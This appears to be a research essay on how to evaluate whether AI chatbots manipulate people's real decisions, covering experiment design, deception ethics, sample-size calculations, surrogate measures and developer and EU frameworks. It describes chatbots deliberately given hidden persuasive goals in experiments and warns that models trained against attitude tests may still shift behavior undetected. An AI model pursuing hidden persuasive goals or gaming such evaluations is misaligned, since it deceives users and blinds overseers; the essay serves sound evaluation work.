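Researchers avoid serious harm by replacing the decision they care about with a safer one. Each replacement changes what they can conclude.

| Substitute | Example | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small sums | A £1 bonus | People may guard their savings more carefully |
| Causes people may already favor | Save the Children | The result may reflect prompting willing people more than overcoming resistance |
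| Invented products | Google DeepMind's supplements | People can't draw on a product's reputation or their own experience |
| Topics on which few people have firm views | Basic income | Weak opinions may change more easily than strong ones |
| Beneficial advice | Vaccination chatbots | The facts and the person's own interests support the advice |

Most of these substitutes probably make influence look stronger than it would be for a serious decision, but using small sums can also cause researchers to miss a danger. A fraudster may ask for £20 first and £20,000 a month later, once the victim trusts them. An experiment that ends after the £20 payment can't show whether the victim would go on to pay the larger sum.

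Beneficial advice is the most attractive substitute, because an effective chatbot leaves participants better off. To learn about harmful advice from it, though, an evaluator has to assume that a chatbot can push people equally well in both directions. The investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues gives a rough test. Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund, so good advice could win over at most 36% and bad advice could mislead at most 64%. Dividing each effect by the share of people it could have moved gives:

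Good advice: more than 20 / 36, or over 55%

Bad advice: less than 30 / 64, or under 47%

Good advice was therefore somewhat more effective among the people it could move, assuming that nobody switched against the advice they received. But bad advice had the larger effect in percentage points, because more people would otherwise have chosen well than badly. An evaluator who tested only good advice would have underestimated the harm bad advice did in that experiment. The comparison may not hold when a bad choice costs more than a few pence.

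Akbulut and colleagues argue that low-level harms are worth measuring because small losses to many people can add up to a large loss for society. This argument applies to a chatbot that costs each user £1, but not to one that leaves most people unaffected and persuades a few to stop taking essential medicine. If one person in 1,000 were that vulnerable, a study of 10,000 people would include about ten of them, too few for a reliable comparison. Researchers often exclude such people to protect them, as Sabour and colleagues did, so the results don't cover those most at risk.

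### Whether researchers may lie about the stakes

Experimental economists largely ban deception, and the journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't publish studies that use it. They object mainly for the practical reason that people who have learned that researchers lie may treat the next real payment as hypothetical. Deception can also harm other researchers' studies. If a psychologist invents a charity, participants on the same online platform may later distrust a real charity in an economist's experiment.

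Psychologists more often accept deception if participants are debriefed afterward. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows it if the study's value justifies it, no method without deception is feasible, and the researchers don't expect it to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. The researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Psychologists argue that some behavior can't be studied any other way. For example, people who know that a chatbot has a hidden goal will probably read its advice more suspiciously.

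Some evidence supports the economists. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants in one experiment and later invited everyone to another. They reported in 2008 that the deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how people behaved when they did. But in 2012 Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson reported two experiments in which earlier deception had no clear effect on later behavior, and a 2020 study by Max Krasnow and colleagues also found little sign of damage. A single deception probably doesn't harm later studies much, but these experiments can't show what happens to people who take part in dozens of deceptive studies a year.

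A 1988 review by Larry Christensen found that people who had been in deceptive experiments generally did not mind or feel harmed. This is reassuring about their welfare, but it doesn't resolve the economists' concern, because someone who did not mind being deceived can still disbelieve the next researcher.

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers distinguish hiding a purpose from lying about payment. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI hid its goal of getting a signature, but the petitions and payments were real. Many economists would accept that, since they usually consider withholding information less serious than stating something false. They object to the invented charities and funds in the Google DeepMind study. Inventing them is hardest to justify when a real charity would do, and easiest when the real choice could hurt someone, as with supplements.

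### Whether debriefing undoes the influence

Debriefing can correct a false belief and still leave some of its effects. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. The researchers then told them that the scores had nothing to do with their performance, but students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received low ones. A longer debriefing, which also explained why first impressions tend to survive such corrections, largely removed the difference.

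Later research suggests that the content of the debriefing matters. Cathy McFarland and colleagues reported in 2007 that false impressions faded more when researchers revealed that the whole test was bogus, not just the score. Gillian Murphy and colleagues followed up people who had read invented news stories and found that debriefing still reduced false memories of those stories six months later. More generally, research on misinformation finds that corrections help but often leave a small part of its effect in place.

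Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants fairly thoroughly, with a video, written text and a required quiz. The quiz could show that participants understood the explanation, but not that their opinions had returned to where they started.

This matters less for the supplements than for the policies, because people who learn that a supplement doesn't exist have no decision left to make about it. But live facial recognition does exist, and someone who learns that the chatbot had a hidden goal may still find its arguments convincing. Some of those arguments may be sound, so a complete return to the original opinion isn't necessarily the right aim.

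Researchers can test whether their debriefing worked by asking participants for their opinions again afterwards and once more a few weeks later. If the chatbot and control groups still differ, the researchers can correct any false claims that participants remember. A quiz about the study's design would not detect those claims.

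## Designing an evaluation of influence

Suppose a company is about to release a new model and wants to know whether the model's advice about saving changes what people do with their money. It can't responsibly experiment with anyone's pension, so it needs to study a smaller decision in which people still have something to lose.

### A choice about £20

The company recruits British adults online and gives each a £20 bonus. They can have it tomorrow, or leave it for eight weeks and get £22. People who leave it can still withdraw the £20 early, but they lose the extra £2. The main outcome is the share of people who choose to leave the money. In a hypothetical pilot study without advice, 30% of people chose to leave it.

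Payment records show what everyone chose, so participants don't have to remember or report it. Bad advice can cost a participant only £2, which makes the study easier to defend to an ethics board. The better choice also depends on the participant's finances. Someone with savings should probably wait eight weeks for the £22, because no ordinary account pays 10% in that time, but someone about to miss a bill may need the £20 now.

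The earlier payment comes tomorrow rather than immediately, so that both payments depend on a promise. Brañas-Garza and colleagues point out that distrust of later payments can distort tests of patience. If the earlier payment were immediate, a chatbot could change people's choices just by reassuring them that the later payment would arrive.

### What to compare the advice with

Each possible comparison group answers a different question.

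| Comparison group | What the difference shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Whether the advice changes decisions at all | Any reminder to think about saving might do the same |
| A written guide with the same facts | What the conversation adds | No difference could mean that both are influential |
| An older model | Whether the release would change anything | Both models could be equally harmful |
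| A human adviser | Whether AI has more influence than people do | Advisers differ, and their time is expensive |

The company wants to know whether the model changes what people do, so the main comparison is with a group that gets no advice. This group chats with an AI about a neutral topic for as long as the advice group chats, so that both groups are equally tired and have spent the same time with a chatbot. Everyone reads the terms of the £20 choice before the chat. Otherwise the advice group might choose differently only because it had heard more about the offer, which was a problem with the control group in the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

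The written guide and the older model are worth adding, but a group advised by humans is harder to justify here. Ten-minute conversations with about 1,370 participants would take nearly 230 hours of an adviser's time, and the company isn't deciding whether to replace advisers.

### What to tell the model

The experiments on donations suggest that a chatbot with a goal can have very different effects from one without, so the company should test both. One group talks to the new model with the instructions ordinary users would get. For two more groups, the same model has a hidden goal. In one group it tries to get people to leave the money, and in the other it tries to get them to take it. The model has to stay honest in both.

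The groups with hidden goals also help detect influence that an average can hide. A good adviser without a hidden goal might tell savers to wait and people in debt to take the cash. If equal numbers switched in each direction, the average would stay at 30% even though the advice had changed many decisions. Comparing people by the advice they received wouldn't fix this, because what they told the model affected that advice. But the company assigns the hidden goals at random, so the difference between those two groups fairly measures how far the model can shift people's decisions.

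If a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal has little effect on people's decisions, someone else might still get a larger effect with better instructions. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. The company should try several sets of instructions in small pilots and use the strongest in the main experiment.

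There are now six groups:

- a neutral chat
- a written guide
- the older model with ordinary instructions
- the new model with ordinary instructions
- the new model with the hidden goal of getting people to leave the money
- the new model with the hidden goal of getting people to take it

### Assignment, follow-up and the plan

A computer assigns each person to a group after they have agreed to take part and read the terms, so anyone who drops out before being assigned can't bias the comparison. Anyone who drops out later receives the £20 the next day and counts as having taken it, so every person assigned has an outcome. The company analyses people in the group they were assigned to, even if they barely used the chatbot. It runs all six groups at the same time so that any change in interest rates or the news happens during the test for all of them.

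The eight-week wait provides the first follow-up. If the advice persuades people to leave the money but they withdraw it a few days later, the payment records will show the withdrawals. After the eight weeks, the company can offer everyone the same choice again without advice. This tests whether the influence lasted, although people who waited the first time may wait again because they earned £2 by doing so.

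Before recruiting anyone, the company should register its plan, including the outcome, the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. If the company compared each of the five other groups with the neutral-chat group and none truly differed, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as about 23%. Naming one main comparison avoids this. Treating all five comparisons as equally important would require a stricter test and about 50% more participants.

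The company should also state in its plan the largest effect it would call negligible. Companies would like to report that a model had no significant effect, and a small enough study can nearly always produce that result. An equivalence test is stricter because the whole confidence interval has to fall within a range the company chose in advance, such as five points either way.

### How many people it takes

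The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If p₀ is the share who leave the money without advice and p₁ is the share with advice, then:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

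The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual choices vary. For a rise from 30% to 35%:

People per group = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The main comparison therefore needs about 2,750 people, and all six groups need about 8,200.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

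| Shares to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 |
| 30% and 33% | 3,760 |
| 35% and 37% | 9,040 |

The third row covers an everyday setting where only 60% of people ask for the advice, which would shrink a five-point effect to three points. The last row compares two models. If the older model raises the share to 35% and the new one raises it to 37%, an experiment with 1,370 people per group will probably find no significant difference. A company could truthfully report that result for ten releases in a row while its models became much more influential.

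Testing whether real and hypothetical stakes give different effects takes far more people. The evaluator needs four groups, as in Fitzgerald's equation, and has to add up the variation in all of them:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / (difference between the two effects)²

Suppose the advice raises the share from 30% to 35% when the money is real and from 30% to 40% when it is hypothetical. The formula gives about 2,790 people in each of the four groups, or 11,150 in all, to detect the five-point difference between these effects. That is about four times the 2,750 needed to detect the five-point effect with real money alone, because there are twice as many groups and each has to be twice as large. Detecting a 2.5-point difference between the effects would take about 44,000 people.

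Few companies will run a large experiment for every model, and they don't need to if they use real money throughout. It makes more sense for several developers or a government institute to pay for one and repeat it occasionally.

### Paying one participant in ten

Researchers can save money by truthfully telling all participants that a random draw will pick one in ten of them and that only the choices of those picked will be carried out. For the six groups, this cuts the bonuses from about £165,000 to £16,500. If everyone also gets £2 for taking part, the total cost falls by a smaller proportion, from roughly £181,000 to £33,000.

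The saving is worthwhile only if people make the same choices as they would when payment is certain, and the evidence on that is mixed. The table includes earlier research that Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite in their papers on giving and patience.

| Decision | One in ten compared with paying everyone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing £1 with a stranger | No significant difference | Brañas-Garza and colleagues |
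| Dividing £5 with a stranger | Gave £2.12 instead of £1.57 | Brañas-Garza and colleagues |
| Dividing money, students in laboratories | Similar in a meta-analysis | Umer, 2023 |
| Bidding for products online | No difference, even at one in a hundred | Ahles and colleagues, 2024 |
| Less money soon or more later | Different choices | Brañas-Garza and colleagues |
| Choosing between gambles | More willing to take risks | Two studies, 1998 and 2020 |

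When the amount was £5, people in the lottery gave about as much as those whose choice was hypothetical (£2.05). Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that people in the lottery responded to the prize's average value, which is only 50p for a one-in-ten chance of £5. If so, the lottery saves no money, because to make the choice feel like one about £20, the company would have to offer £200 to one person in ten, which costs the same as paying everyone £20.

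The confusion over the word "hypothetical" may also explain this. People who read it still saw, on average, a 30% chance of real money, so they may have expected payment at least as much as people in the lottery did.

These results all concern average choices, so they don't show whether a lottery changes the effect of advice. Fitzgerald acknowledges this but still recommends that economists accept lotteries, partly because they let researchers with little funding use real stakes. That practical argument is sensible, but he offers no evidence that lotteries preserve treatment effects, and he rejects hypothetical stakes for lacking the same evidence.

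A lottery can be the better way to detect an effect even if it shrinks that effect. On the budget above, the company could recruit 5.5 times as many people with a lottery, which would make its estimates about 2.3 times as precise. Certain payment would be the better choice only if the lottery shrank the effect by more than 57%. But any shrinkage is a problem if the company wants to know how large the effect is.

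In this experiment, the company should pay everyone rather than hold a lottery. The £20 choice tests patience, and paying by lottery seems to affect that kind of decision. A lottery would also weaken the first follow-up, because only the winners would have money to withdraw. That would leave about 137 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 16 points or more. A university with a small grant might reasonably choose the lottery.

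### Participants who guess the purpose

A long chat about the benefits of saving could easily produce a demand effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), by Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth, measured how strong these effects can be. In 11 standard tasks, the researchers told some participants that they expected a higher choice than usual and others that they expected a lower one. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The gap was about 0.6 when the researchers said outright that participants would be doing them a favor by complying.

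They describe typical demand effects as probably modest, but an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is slightly larger than the one the company hopes to detect in this experiment. When 30% of people leave the money, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 46 percentage points, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 points.

The same method can show how much of a result demand could explain. The company adds a hint for some people in both the advice group and the no-advice group, and suppose it gets these results:

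| | Hint to take the money | No hint | Hint to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Advice | 32% | 35% | 38% |

The measured effect is 5 points. In the worst case, everyone in the advice group had already guessed that they should leave the money, and everyone in the other group had guessed the opposite. The hints push each group the other way, so the lowest plausible effect is 32 − 33, or −1 point. The highest is 38 − 27, or 11 points. These bounds hold only if the hints are at least as strong as people's own guesses.

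The lower bound is pessimistic, because people who chatted about gardening have no reason to think they should take the money. If both groups had guessed the same thing, the effect would be 5 points in every column. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson also found little evidence of demand effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). When they repeated five experiments and told some participants what the researchers expected, the treatment effects did not change. But none of those participants had just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for one answer.

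Comparing the chatbot with the written guide is a cheaper way to check for demand effects. If the guide recommends leaving the money as clearly as the chatbot does, its readers can guess the study's purpose just as easily, so a larger effect from the chatbot is harder to attribute to demand. The hints require four extra groups, so the company might use them once for each kind of task rather than for every model.

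### When a cheap measure can stand in

Running such an experiment for every model would be slow, so developers would like a surrogate outcome, such as a change in people's attitudes to saving. A medical trial shows why a plausible surrogate isn't enough. After a heart attack, patients with more irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in the late 1980s, tested drugs that suppressed these beats. For two of the drugs, patients who took the drug died more often than those who took a placebo.

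Attitudes to saving could mislead in the same way, so the evaluator needs to compare effects across many conditions, where each condition is a combination of a model, a set of instructions and a topic:

Effect on behavior = a + b × effect on the surrogate + error

For a good surrogate, b is clearly above zero and the errors are small. The constant a should be close to zero, because otherwise a chatbot that left attitudes unchanged would still change behavior.

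Checking whether a surrogate predicts effects on real decisions takes a lot of data. The petition experiments had 15 and 8 conditions, too few to tell a useless surrogate from a moderately good one. If the observed correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the decision were 0.85, the evaluator would need about 29 conditions for the 95% confidence interval, calculated with Fisher's z-transformation, to stay above 0.7. With 1,370 people in each condition, that is about 40,000 people.

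Counting manipulative techniques would be cheaper still, but the counts did not reliably predict influence in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

A surrogate that works for today's models, such as a change in attitudes, needs to be rechecked on new ones. A newer model might affect people differently, for example by helping them set up a standing order without changing what they think about saving. Developers can also make a surrogate unreliable by training on it. A company that trains its models until they no longer shift attitudes in tests may get models that change behavior in ways the tests don't detect.

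### Screening first, then confirming

Until someone validates a surrogate, cheap tests can help developers decide what to study but can't show that a model is safe. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. Run automated tests on every version, including refusals, manipulative techniques and conversations with simulated users.
2. Measure attitudes or hypothetical choices in people for versions that score high or differ from earlier ones.
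3. Run a real-stakes experiment on the versions with the largest effects, and on a few randomly chosen versions that the cheap tests passed.
4. After release, check whether people in ordinary use seek the advice and follow it.

The random choices in the third step check the screening, as with the rejected chatbot scripts. Suppose a developer screens 20 versions for each release. The screening flags four and passes 16, one of which is highly influential. Testing three of the 16 at random gives a 19% chance of including that one. Over ten releases with the same pattern, the chance of including at least one such version is about 87%. Random testing is therefore better for judging the screening than for catching any particular influential version.

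OpenAI's framework also begins with tests that are easy to run and stand in for a model's real risks. Under the framework, some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but scoring above that level on a test doesn't prove that it has. This makes sense for a skill such as finding software flaws, because a model that fails the easy tasks will probably fail the hard ones. A low score on attitude change doesn't help rule out manipulation in the same way, because a version of the model that changes opinions less may collect just as many petition signatures.

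### What developers and regulators require

As of December 2026, the EU has the most demanding rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to *AI Act Documents*, written by the chairs who led the chapter's drafting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says developers who sign up to the chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code lists possible methods, such as studies with people, benchmarks and simulations, but doesn't specifically require an experiment on manipulation.

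Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

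Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what it labels an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. Because the definition includes behavior, attitude scores alone can't show that a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of its risks.

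Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the case for its safety. To judge this, the company looks at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. This approach could miss a version retrained to be warmer or more insistent, which might influence people more without being better at mathematics or coding.

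In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its main system for judging severe risks, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead cites the company's rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

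OpenAI included manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU's Code. The framework defines risk levels for the other three areas but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's position is reasonable for organised propaganda. The harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches, which no test of a model can measure, and monitoring can find the accounts behind the campaign. Monitoring is much less useful for private advice, because chat logs don't show whether the advice changed a decision.

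Other developers also publish on harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on it next to those on weapons and cybersecurity. But neither Google DeepMind's threshold nor OpenAI's framework specifies how many percentage points of influence would be too many, and the Code leaves developers to set their own levels. A company that ran the £20 experiment would have to choose a number itself, and should do so before seeing the results.
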